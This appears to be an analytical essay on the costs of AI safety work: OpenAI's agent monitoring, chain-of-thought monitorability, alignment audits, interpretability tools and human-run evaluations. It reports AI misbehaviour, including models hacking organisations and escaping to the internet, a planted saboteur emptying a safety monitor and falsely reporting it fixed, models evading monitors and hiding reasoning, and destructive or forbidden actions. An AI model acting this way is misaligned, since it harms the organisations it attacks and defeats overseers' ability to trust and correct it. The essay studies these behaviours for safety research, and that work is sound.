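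Other companies soon reported incidents too, several of which are listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On July 30, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations, which its staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. Meta and Google disclosed similar events in August and September. After that, any large developer could expect that misbehaviour it missed in a test might end up in the news. The forum post behind the redundancy argument dates the commercial incentive for this kind of safety work from the Hugging Face break-in, and the companies' behaviour since then is consistent with that. The incentive was also much stronger than anything Delaney and colleagues could have allowed for in their 2024 forecast about control.

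### The new monitoring system

OpenAI extended its monitoring in three steps. On August 7, after worrying results from Astra's hacking tests, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. Astra had played no part in the break-in. On August 18, OpenAI described a wider rule for training and evaluations that also covered Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When it released Astra in September, it extended monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools.

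| Work by OpenAI's models | Monitoring before the incident | Monitoring by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with tools | Many of the largest runs | All runs, for models at least as capable as Sol |
| Evaluations with tools | None on those in the incident | All evaluations, for models at least as capable as Sol |
| Internal coding agents | A significant majority of use | All use of Astra with tools |
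| Customers' use of Astra with tools | Astra not yet released | All use |

OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment during what *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described as a shift of resources towards safety.

The new system works in stages, much like the classifier cascades at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Small detectors read the model's activations at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing. The investigators check the agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

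OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company seems able to meet these times, since its monitors took less than 15 minutes to catch the model that reached the internet during training in September. A false alarm can now interrupt an expensive training run, so a monitor that uses less computing but raises more false alarms may not be cheaper overall.

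Since activation detectors cost almost nothing to run, the investigators presumably account for nearly all of the system's overhead of roughly 20%. The overhead is then about

*p* × *C*

where *p* is the share of the agents' work that the detectors pass on and *C* is the computing needed to investigate that work, relative to what the agents used to do it. An overhead of 20% could mean that investigators examine a fifth of the work and use as much computing on it as the agents did. It could also mean that they examine a twentieth and use four times as much.

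Anthropic made its largest saving on classifiers by replacing an expensive first check with a probe. OpenAI's system already starts with something similar, so further savings have to come from sending fewer cases for investigation or investigating them more cheaply. Both are probably harder than replacing the first check. An investigator may have to follow hours of an agent's work to decide whether it had permission to do what it did.

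### Whether a 20% bill makes outside work redundant

If engineers halved the 20% overhead, the 120 units of computing that now support 100 units of agents' work would support about 109. OpenAI would have no trouble using the extra capacity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the company restricted work on Astra on August 7, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and other models took up about 85% of what this freed.

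According to the same publication, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices by mid-August, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Monitoring at 20% of that cost would add more than $120 a day for the median researcher and more than $1,400 for the heaviest users. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but it has many researchers and their use is growing fast.

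In August, a spokesperson said the overhead came from internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company did not disclose what share of its computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the total bill. The bill has grown since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that monitoring customers' use of tools came "with significant compute cost", and that part of the bill grows with sales. OpenAI does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030.

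All this supports the view that outside work on cutting the cost of monitoring is now redundant. OpenAI pays for its own monitoring, the cost grows with use, and OpenAI has the activations, chains of thought and records of real incidents that a better monitor needs. It also moves quickly. It described a working multistage system less than a month after disclosing its part in the incident. If OpenAI cut its monitoring overhead as fast as Anthropic cut its classifier overhead, it would reach about 1% by the summer of 2027, and an outside team starting now would have to beat that without access to OpenAI's models. The team is unlikely to speed OpenAI up by much more than the zero to two months that outsiders saved Anthropic.

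A shortage of staff won't slow the largest companies much either. In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down. By late November it had postponed training its next model, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out the steps it was taking. Mathur reports that the dozens of technical employees it had already moved came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, and that the next hundred or more include senior technical leaders. Inference engineers specialise in running models cheaply, the skill needed for cheaper monitoring. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the move.

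The first argument that outside research is not redundant is that the incentive to monitor is so recent. A reason to monitor that appeared in a month could weaken as memories of the incident fade, and OpenAI set its own monitoring rules. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing, a figure unrelated to the present 20% overhead, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune (2024) reported that it never fulfilled the pledge, and the team that was to use the computing broke up in less than a year. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's response to the 2026 incident looked genuine, but said that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

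A lower overhead would make the rules easier to keep. At 20%, a company that stopped monitoring half its agents' work would save 10 units of computing for every 100 the agents use. At 2%, it would save one, which is hardly worth the risk of bad publicity. If attention to the problem is going to fade in a year or two, lowering the overhead before then could matter for much longer than the few months by which an outside team speeds up the work. The company's own engineers may well lower it in time, but the outside work has some value if there is even a modest chance that they won't.

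Companies also have reasons unrelated to cost for continuing to monitor agents. Amodei says he asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this a "cool dynamic" but worries that candidates may name a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want. A company has most reason to pay for control measures when a misbehaving agent would damage its own systems, customers or reputation, and least when the damage would fall on others or come much later.

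Another reason for doubt is that a company can lower its bill by making its detectors less sensitive. Outsiders can help by testing whether a cheaper monitor still works. Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed a score for this, g-mean², in *Monitoring Monitorability*. It multiplies the share of relevant cases that a monitor catches by the share of other cases that it correctly lets through. A monitor that catches 80% and lets through 95% scores 0.76, and one that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI has since released most of the datasets and the code for computing the score (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). METR and Redwood Research also investigated the July incident independently, so outsiders have had some access to evidence from real failures.

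Outside work probably could have helped more before July 2026, when the companies wanted it less. If someone had persuaded OpenAI in the spring to monitor its hacking tests, the company might have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. But it isn't clear that OpenAI would have done so even with a cheaper monitor. The company attributes the gap in monitoring to its judgment of which work was riskiest, and does not mention cost. Showing that evaluations could themselves be dangerous might have helped more than halving the price of a monitor.

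### Cheaper models whose reasoning is harder to read

Trying to save compute can also work against monitoring, because a company can save much more by making the model itself more efficient than by making its monitor more efficient. One way to make the model more efficient is recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, which OpenAI used in part of Astra.

A conventional reasoning model passes each token through its layers once and writes a piece of text, which it then uses as input for the next step. Its longer lines of reasoning therefore pass through words that a monitor can read. In a looped model, a block of layers takes its own output back as input several times before the model writes anything. Each pass does some of the reasoning, but the intermediate results are lists of numbers that people can't read.

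Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that, in studies, looped models matched conventional ones with 50% to 90% less computing. Suppose a conventional model uses 100 units of computing and its monitor uses 20, for a total of 120. A looped model at the cautious end of that range would use 50. Even if its reasoning were so hard to follow that monitoring took 40 units, the total would be 90. The conventional model would still use more than that if its monitor needed no computing at all. Research on monitors that use less computing therefore can't remove an incentive of this size to switch to looped models.

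Astra's own saving may be much smaller. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to these design changes, and called strengthening it a core goal of OpenAI's research. Several of the experts Kahn quotes worry less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, pointed out that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. Companies also have a second commercial reason to go further, because hidden reasoning is harder for rivals to copy by training on a model's output.

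Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. According to its system card, it has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It evaded monitoring in some tests where OpenAI told it to do so. OpenAI found no sign that it hides messages in innocent-looking text. The card's summary does not specify how much of the change, if any, comes from recurrent depth.

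This makes Astra's good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI sees this as evidence of better alignment, and other tests support that view. But a model that reveals less in its reasoning could receive fewer flags without behaving any better. Either way, investigators would have fewer cases to examine and the overhead would fall. A company that reports a cheaper monitor should therefore show that the monitor still catches known misbehaviour in its newest model.

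### The monitorability tax

Keeping a model's reasoning readable has a drawback, which OpenAI calls the monitorability tax. To study it, OpenAI researchers trained a family of models. Pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, used about a hundred times as much computing for the largest model as for the smallest. The researchers gave every model the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding, let each one reason at different lengths, and compared the models at matched levels of capability.

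A small model that reasoned at length could perform as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning in its activations without writing it down. The small model needs more text to do the same work, and a monitor can read that text.

Suppose the large model uses 10 units of computing per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, for 10,000 units. The small one uses 2 units per token but needs 7,000 tokens, for 14,000 units, so the tax is 40%. If the company instead used the extra 4,000 units to let the large model reason for longer, it would get somewhat better answers but less readable reasoning. The tax can therefore also be a loss of capability. OpenAI described that loss as slight and the gain in monitorability as large, though it trained each model only once and one of them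 did not fit the trend well. It also did not count the extra time users would wait for a small model to finish.

Readable reasoning may offset some of the tax by making monitors more effective. OpenAI found that a monitor's performance improved faster with added computing when the monitor could read the chain of thought. But the savings in monitoring would have to be large to offset the whole tax. If a readable model cut the monitoring overhead from 20% to 10%, the company would break even at a tax of about 9%, since 1.09 × 1.10 ≈ 1.20. At a tax of 40%, the total would rise from 1.20 to 1.40 × 1.10 = 1.54 times the computing of the original model, which a company would accept for safety but not to save money.

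OpenAI also tried a way to get more readable reasoning with less computing. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything suspect, and gave the monitor the model's reasoning about that question too. This generally improved monitoring, most of all for models that had reasoned only briefly at first. The follow-up uses extra computing only when someone wants a closer look, so it would suit the later stages of a monitoring system. The results are preliminary, and the team tried only a few kinds of question.

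Keeping monitoring effective can also limit how companies train their models. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it writing about misbehaving can teach it to hide its intentions while it goes on misbehaving. A company that wants honest chains of thought may therefore have to give up a training method that would make its models look better in the short run.

Outside researchers can probably add more here than on the cost of the monitors. A company that accepts the monitorability tax bears all of it, while rivals that refuse can save money, so each has reason to put off work on designs that are both efficient and readable. Kokotajlo wants an industry-wide standard with careful technical specifications, which rivals might accept more readily if a neutral group wrote it. Outsiders could also use the tests that OpenAI released to compare looped and conventional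 designs on small models, although the results might not hold for the largest ones.

Such tests are best done early, because a company that has spent months training a model around an opaque design will be reluctant to discard it. Anthropic says it now assesses the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training, when rejecting one is still fairly easy.

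## Interpretability and alignment audits

A company pays for an alignment audit once per model. Most of the money goes to specialists' time, and some to training runs done only for the audit. Since the cost doesn't grow with use of the model, companies probably have little reason to make audits cheaper.

Anthropic has nevertheless made some of its audits much cheaper. It audits often, and published alignment assessments of at least five models between April and November 2026. A finished model waits for release during its audit, so a slow audit also costs the company sales. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* named researchers' time as a major obstacle and warned that people working unaided might not keep up with new models. The other obstacle was that nobody could tell what an audit had missed.

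### What happens in an audit

Anthropic's answer to the second obstacle is the auditing game, in which one group trains a model with a secret flaw and another looks for it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring that developers use during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the other three could also examine its internals and training data.

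A later game was closer to what Anthropic does before a release. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, began with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's code. They told it to sabotage the company's work, deleted the instruction and the model's private reasoning from the records, and trained new models on what was left. This produced three models that sabotaged Anthropic without any instruction. When the team asked one of them to repair a crashing safety monitor, it emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported the problem fixed. The game also included two harmless models.

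The team then ran Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool. An AI auditor worked from about 700 short scenario descriptions, playing the users and tools in each as the models responded. Another model scored the roughly 2,100 resulting transcripts for signs of misbehaviour.

Finally, Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to work out which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

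The automated audit alone would have caught only one of the three. It scored the incriminating transcripts correctly almost every time, but its overall report omitted many of them, and they didn't stand out in the average scores because all five models also misbehaved in other ways. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Reading all 2,100 would have taken 175 hours at five minutes each, so the tool saved nearly all of the labour, though an expert still had to do the final review.

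These saboteurs were easier to catch because nobody had trained them to hide. One wrote about its secret goal in its reasoning. A model that did slightly poor work and passed it off as honest error would be much harder to detect. An auditor might have to compare its average performance over many tasks, which Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated agents do well.

### Automated auditing

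Anthropic's 2025 agents did not match the human teams. A single agent, working on the model from the Marks game under realistic conditions, found the hidden goal 13% of the time. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰), but the agents tended to fixate on their early guesses, and a person or system still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Two other agents had narrower jobs. One wrote tests for a specified behaviour, and in 88% of its attempts the tests could tell models with the behaviour from models without it. The other searched broadly for problems and found 7 of the 10 that researchers had planted.

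Petri grew out of this work. Anthropic released it for free in October 2025 and tried it on 14 models with 111 scenarios. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, and the tool builds the setting, holds the conversations and picks out the worst results. Testing an idea takes the researcher minutes. Someone previously had to write the fake emails and tools, run the models and read all the conversations.

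Participants in MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program developed Petri, so its developers were only partly outside Anthropic. Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, Anthropic handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other companies and governments would regard its results as neutral. The UK's AI Security Institute also uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

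Google DeepMind's own automated audit, *Gram* (2026), puts Gemini models into 17 simulated jobs that give them a reason to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, and DeepMind attributes many of these cases to overeagerness. *ANCHOR* (2026) extends automated audits to agents that work through a command line, using an auditor that plays a malicious user. Its developers argue that earlier auditors either refused to play this role or failed to draw out harmful work, which made the models look safer than they were.

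*AuditBench* is the best test of how well cheap audits work. Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them Anthropic Fellows or MATS participants, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russian interests in policy discussions, then trained it not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model with one extra tool at a time and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

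| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. They also depend on the helper model, because without it the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation. Petri's summaries lowered the overall rate because agents spent their effort on whatever Petri had flagged. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve dramatic sabotage, but few of the hidden behaviours did.

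Each investigation ended after the agent had written 25,000 tokens. At the current price of Claude Fable 5.2, a far more capable model than Haiku 4.5, writing that much text costs $1. If the agent also read a million tokens, the total would be $9, plus the cost of running the model under investigation. Sixteen attempts would cost less than $150. Computing is therefore a small part of such an audit's cost, and further savings have to come from reducing the human labor of inventing scenarios and checking results.

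Auditing with less computation can also mean catching less unsafe behavior. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) uses a set of rules to select which actions in records of agents' work a language model should check. Without the rules, the checks caught 81.5% of unsafe records and used 47,800 tokens per run. With carefully tuned rules, they used 14,600 tokens, 69% fewer, but caught 72.8% of unsafe records. They also flagged half as many harmless records. Before tuning, the rules saved far fewer tokens, and the checks caught only 37% of unsafe records.

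### The price of looking inside a model

Interpretability tools can require a great deal of computing before an audit begins. The most expensive in wide use is the sparse autoencoder. Each number in a model's activations at a given point, *x*, contributes to many unrelated ideas. The autoencoder converts *x* into a much longer list, *f*, that is nearly all zeros, and then tries to rebuild *x* from it:

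*f* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

Here σ is a function that sets small values to zero, and training finds the weights *W* and *b* that minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in *f*).

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding *x*, and the second penalises using many entries at once. If training goes well, each entry stands for something a person can recognise, such as criticism of government regulation. An auditor can then see which of these features are active when the model answers a question.

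An autoencoder works only for the part of the model that supplied its training data, so a full set for one model contains hundreds of them, and a new model needs a new set. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's set for its Gemma 2 models, has more than 400 autoencoders and required more than 20% as much computing as training GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) also put the computing at about 15% of that used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The activations used as training data filled about 20 pebibytes. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), who built the set, say the high cost of training such a set limits research outside industry.

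Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2*, required about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much, and more than a trillion trained parameters (Google DeepMind, 2025). It covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models and includes tools that follow features from one layer to another. The computing needed for those tools would ordinarily grow with the square of the number of layers, but McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used a method that makes it grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They still describe a good set as costly compared with probes or steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

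### Why Google DeepMind changed course

By then DeepMind had decided to put less effort into improving sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at the company tested whether these autoencoders could help detect harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks. The team trained detectors on some kinds of jailbreak and tested them on others. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training data. One with about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

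The team also relied on other groups' negative results, including those of Kantamneni and colleagues. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) have since added to the doubts in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered 9% of those features.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes how the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses problems where it can measure progress and starts with the simplest method that might work. The paper's main example is an audit at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown a 0% misalignment rate on the company's existing tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They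 had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked at least as well as anything they got from autoencoders.

A project that halved the cost of training autoencoders in 2024 would therefore have saved DeepMind money on a tool it was about to use less. Outsiders helped DeepMind more by testing whether the tool was worth having. But autoencoders are still good at suggesting things nobody thought to look for. In *AuditBench*, they helped the agent discover one model's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, although it succeeded in 15 with the best tools that needed no access to the model's internals. Anthropic also found that interpretability tools were key to solving the Marks game. Smith and colleagues named making much cheaper autoencoders of acceptable quality as a worthwhile project, and academics who can't afford their own would probably benefit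 most.

### Reasons to audit and reasons not to

Some of what a company learns from an audit is commercially useful, such as why a model flatters users or deletes their files, which engineers want to know anyway. Interpretability research also attracts recruits, as Delaney and colleagues noted in their 2024 forecast, and it produced activation probes, which now save companies money on classifiers. Companies can also use good audit results as publicity. In July 2026, Anthropic cited its automated audit when it introduced Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date.

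The main commercial argument against a thorough audit is that it might find a problem that delays the release. Suppose an audit costs $200,000 and has a 5% chance of uncovering a problem that takes six weeks to fix, while the new model would earn the company an extra $10 million a day. The expected cost of the delay is 0.05 × 42 × $10 million = $21 million, about a hundred times the cost of the audit, so making the audit free would hardly change the company's calculation. A company would have more reason to audit if it expected to lose a lot of money from an undetected problem, and more companies probably expect that since the Hugging Face break-in.

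Anthropic has published unfavourable findings about its own models. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for its users, and that the model's internals indicated awareness of transgressing at the time. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 was a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour. These reports are some evidence against the suspicion that companies hide bad results. But Anthropic released both models, which suggests that a moderately bad result doesn't delay a release, so the fear of delay may matter mainly for severe findings.

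Audits have a formal role in Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the alignment assessment as one reason to think that severe, pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed, and it describes a review before the company uses a new model internally. The company's overall rating has become less reassuring. In October 2025, Anthropic called the risk from misalignment in its deployed models very low. By November 2026, according to Help Net Security, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

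### What the 2026 system cards include

Companies describe these audits in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's are the most detailed on automated auditing. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a reader's summary of its method, describes 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, with scores on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. In April 2026, Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos Preview with a wide-ranging alignment assessment. According to *Section 4b*, from the same set of summaries, the assessment included analyses of the model's internals and a test of whether Claude favours transcripts it believes Claude wrote. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic also reviewed the training data, monitored the model's use inside the company and collected reports from people who had tried it. It then had Claude review the assessment, which costs little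 but provides little independent scrutiny.

DeepMind's 17 scenarios in *Gram* cover much less ground but test coding and research agents in more depth. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes work by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had limited time and could not finish testing how well monitors can follow the model when it works as an agent. OpenAI released the model without those results. The institute, Frontier Design and METR also tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release.

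The biggest omission is that none of these audits can establish that it would catch a model that was good at hiding. Anthropic checked its own methods in the January game, but only against saboteurs that didn't try to hide. Recent models also suspect more often that they are being tested, and Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced this suspicion more than any other recent Claude model. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used forbidden files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Part of that improvement could come from better recognition of tests, as it did for Sonnet 4.5.

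More realistic tests can reduce the problem. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and its developers revised the scenarios by hand. With both changes, Claude models noticed they were being tested a median of 47% less often, compared with 37% for the classifier alone and 22% for the revised scenarios alone. But the revised scenarios hid the temptations so well that some models never came across them. A later add-on runs tests with the instructions and software the model would have in real use, which an outsider can copy only if the company shares them.

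### Where outside work on cost would still help

An outside group that builds another general-purpose tool for automated audits will compete with Petri, a free tool that a nonprofit is developing and that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute already use. Companies also have good reason to cut the hours their staff spend reading transcripts, because this reading delays releases. Outside work on general-purpose audit tools or on reducing transcript reading is likely to be as redundant as outside work on classifiers.

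Models that conceal their behaviour are a better subject. On the hardest models in *AuditBench*, which had learned their behaviour from examples and were trained more strongly not to confess it, the agent succeeded in only 22% of runs. No tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A company that passes its current audits gains little commercially from a method that would make them harder to pass. Outsiders can work on this cheaply, because the benchmark's models and agent are public and each attempt costs a few dollars. Anthropic has also released an open-source replication of the model from the Marks game. The results may not carry over to frontier models, whose flaws are not planted and may be spread more widely through the network. But methods that fail to find planted flaws are unlikely to deserve much trust elsewhere.

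Outside researchers are also needed to make independent audits cheaper. When Anthropic makes its own audits cheaper, it can use what its staff know about the model, its training data and its internals. An outside auditor has to learn all this anew for each company. If better tools halved the time that Apollo Research's six people need at OpenAI, they could also audit a second company, which matters more than the money saved because such specialists are scarce. OpenAI would gain little from freeing Apollo to work elsewhere, so it has no strong reason to develop such tools itself.

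## Evaluations that are slow and expensive to run

Capability evaluations vary widely in price. The cheapest are automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a set of questions or short tasks and grades the results. Once a benchmark exists, running it on a new model costs little beyond the computing time.

Other evaluations need people as well. Trials with human participants measure how much a model helps them, and most of the money goes to staff, participants and workspace. Long agent tasks give a model work that would take a professional hours or days, and testers have to pay professionals to do the same work for comparison. In expert red-teaming, specialists attack a model or its safeguards, and the cost depends mainly on their hours.

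In 2024, Tech Policy Press estimated the cost of a set of pre-release tests at $235,000. That figure is probably too low for the tests companies need now, because one human trial has since cost eight times as much.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, benchmarks could no longer rule out that AI would help a beginner make a biological weapon. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by Luca Righetti for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. But answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models' knowledge helps beginners in the laboratory.

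The team recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. In one group, 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with misuse classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

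Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant across all participants. The team pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

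Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, says it cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. The cost was about $12,400 per participant. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, which works out to about $84 for each hour a participant spent in the laboratory. Most of the costs were fixed, and letting the same people use another model would have added little. Righetti thinks a shortage of people who can organise such trials holds them back more than money does.

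Even at that price, the trial was too small. For a 90% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs roughly

*n* = 8.6 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. The team had assumed success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, for which the formula gives 72, close to the 75 or so that it planned for. But far fewer people succeeded than anyone expected. At the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, detecting a doubling would take about 350 people in each group.

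Learning more from each participant would cut the cost of a trial. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far people got, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. A trial that mainly measured progress through the steps would need fewer participants. But such progress is less alarming than a finished virus, so people could argue about what the result meant.

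Time is a bigger obstacle for companies than money. Righetti notes that they typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it, and that four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. Companies are unlikely to hold back a model for eight weeks to run such a trial. Righetti therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps one every six months, to check the benchmarks that companies run on each model.

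This works only if a company can still act on a bad result. It can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs itself, but it can't recall a model whose weights it has published. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes a British official's estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier in hacking. If the gap in biology is similar, a trial of frontier models would have to report within about five months to give much warning. Hong and colleagues published nearly eight months after their first session.

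### Timing professionals on long tasks

METR also pays people to work on tasks, but it does so to measure how long the tasks take them. It needs these times because it describes an AI agent's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the contractors as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average.

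Paying people to time tasks costs more as models improve. If three contractors attempt each task at $100 an hour, an 8-hour task costs $2,400 to time and an 80-hour task costs $24,000. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if wages and the number of contractors stay the same, the cost of timing a task at the limit of what models can do rises about tenfold a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

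Most of METR's original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, according to a METR progress report (2026). Once models could do nearly all of them, the measurements became very imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added harder tasks, on which the best public models reach up to 27 hours.

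METR estimated how long some of the new tasks would take people, because paying professionals for weeks of work on each would be very expensive. Estimates are also easier to get wrong. An earlier way of saving money may have made models look more capable than they are. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR as saying that single mistakes rarely have serious consequences in its tasks, partly to keep the human comparisons affordable. In real work, single mistakes often do have serious consequences.

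So far AI has not taken over designing such tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. People who are good at designing evaluations therefore seem likely to stay useful for longer than those who work on cheaper classifiers.

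### A test network that took five months to build

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike in its earlier ranges, AISI did not deliberately plant a way in.

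AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These are low prices for what the models did, which included original security research. However, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

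Building the range was much more expensive. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

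The full price of testing one model is therefore

cost per model = cost of building ÷ number of models tested + cost of running

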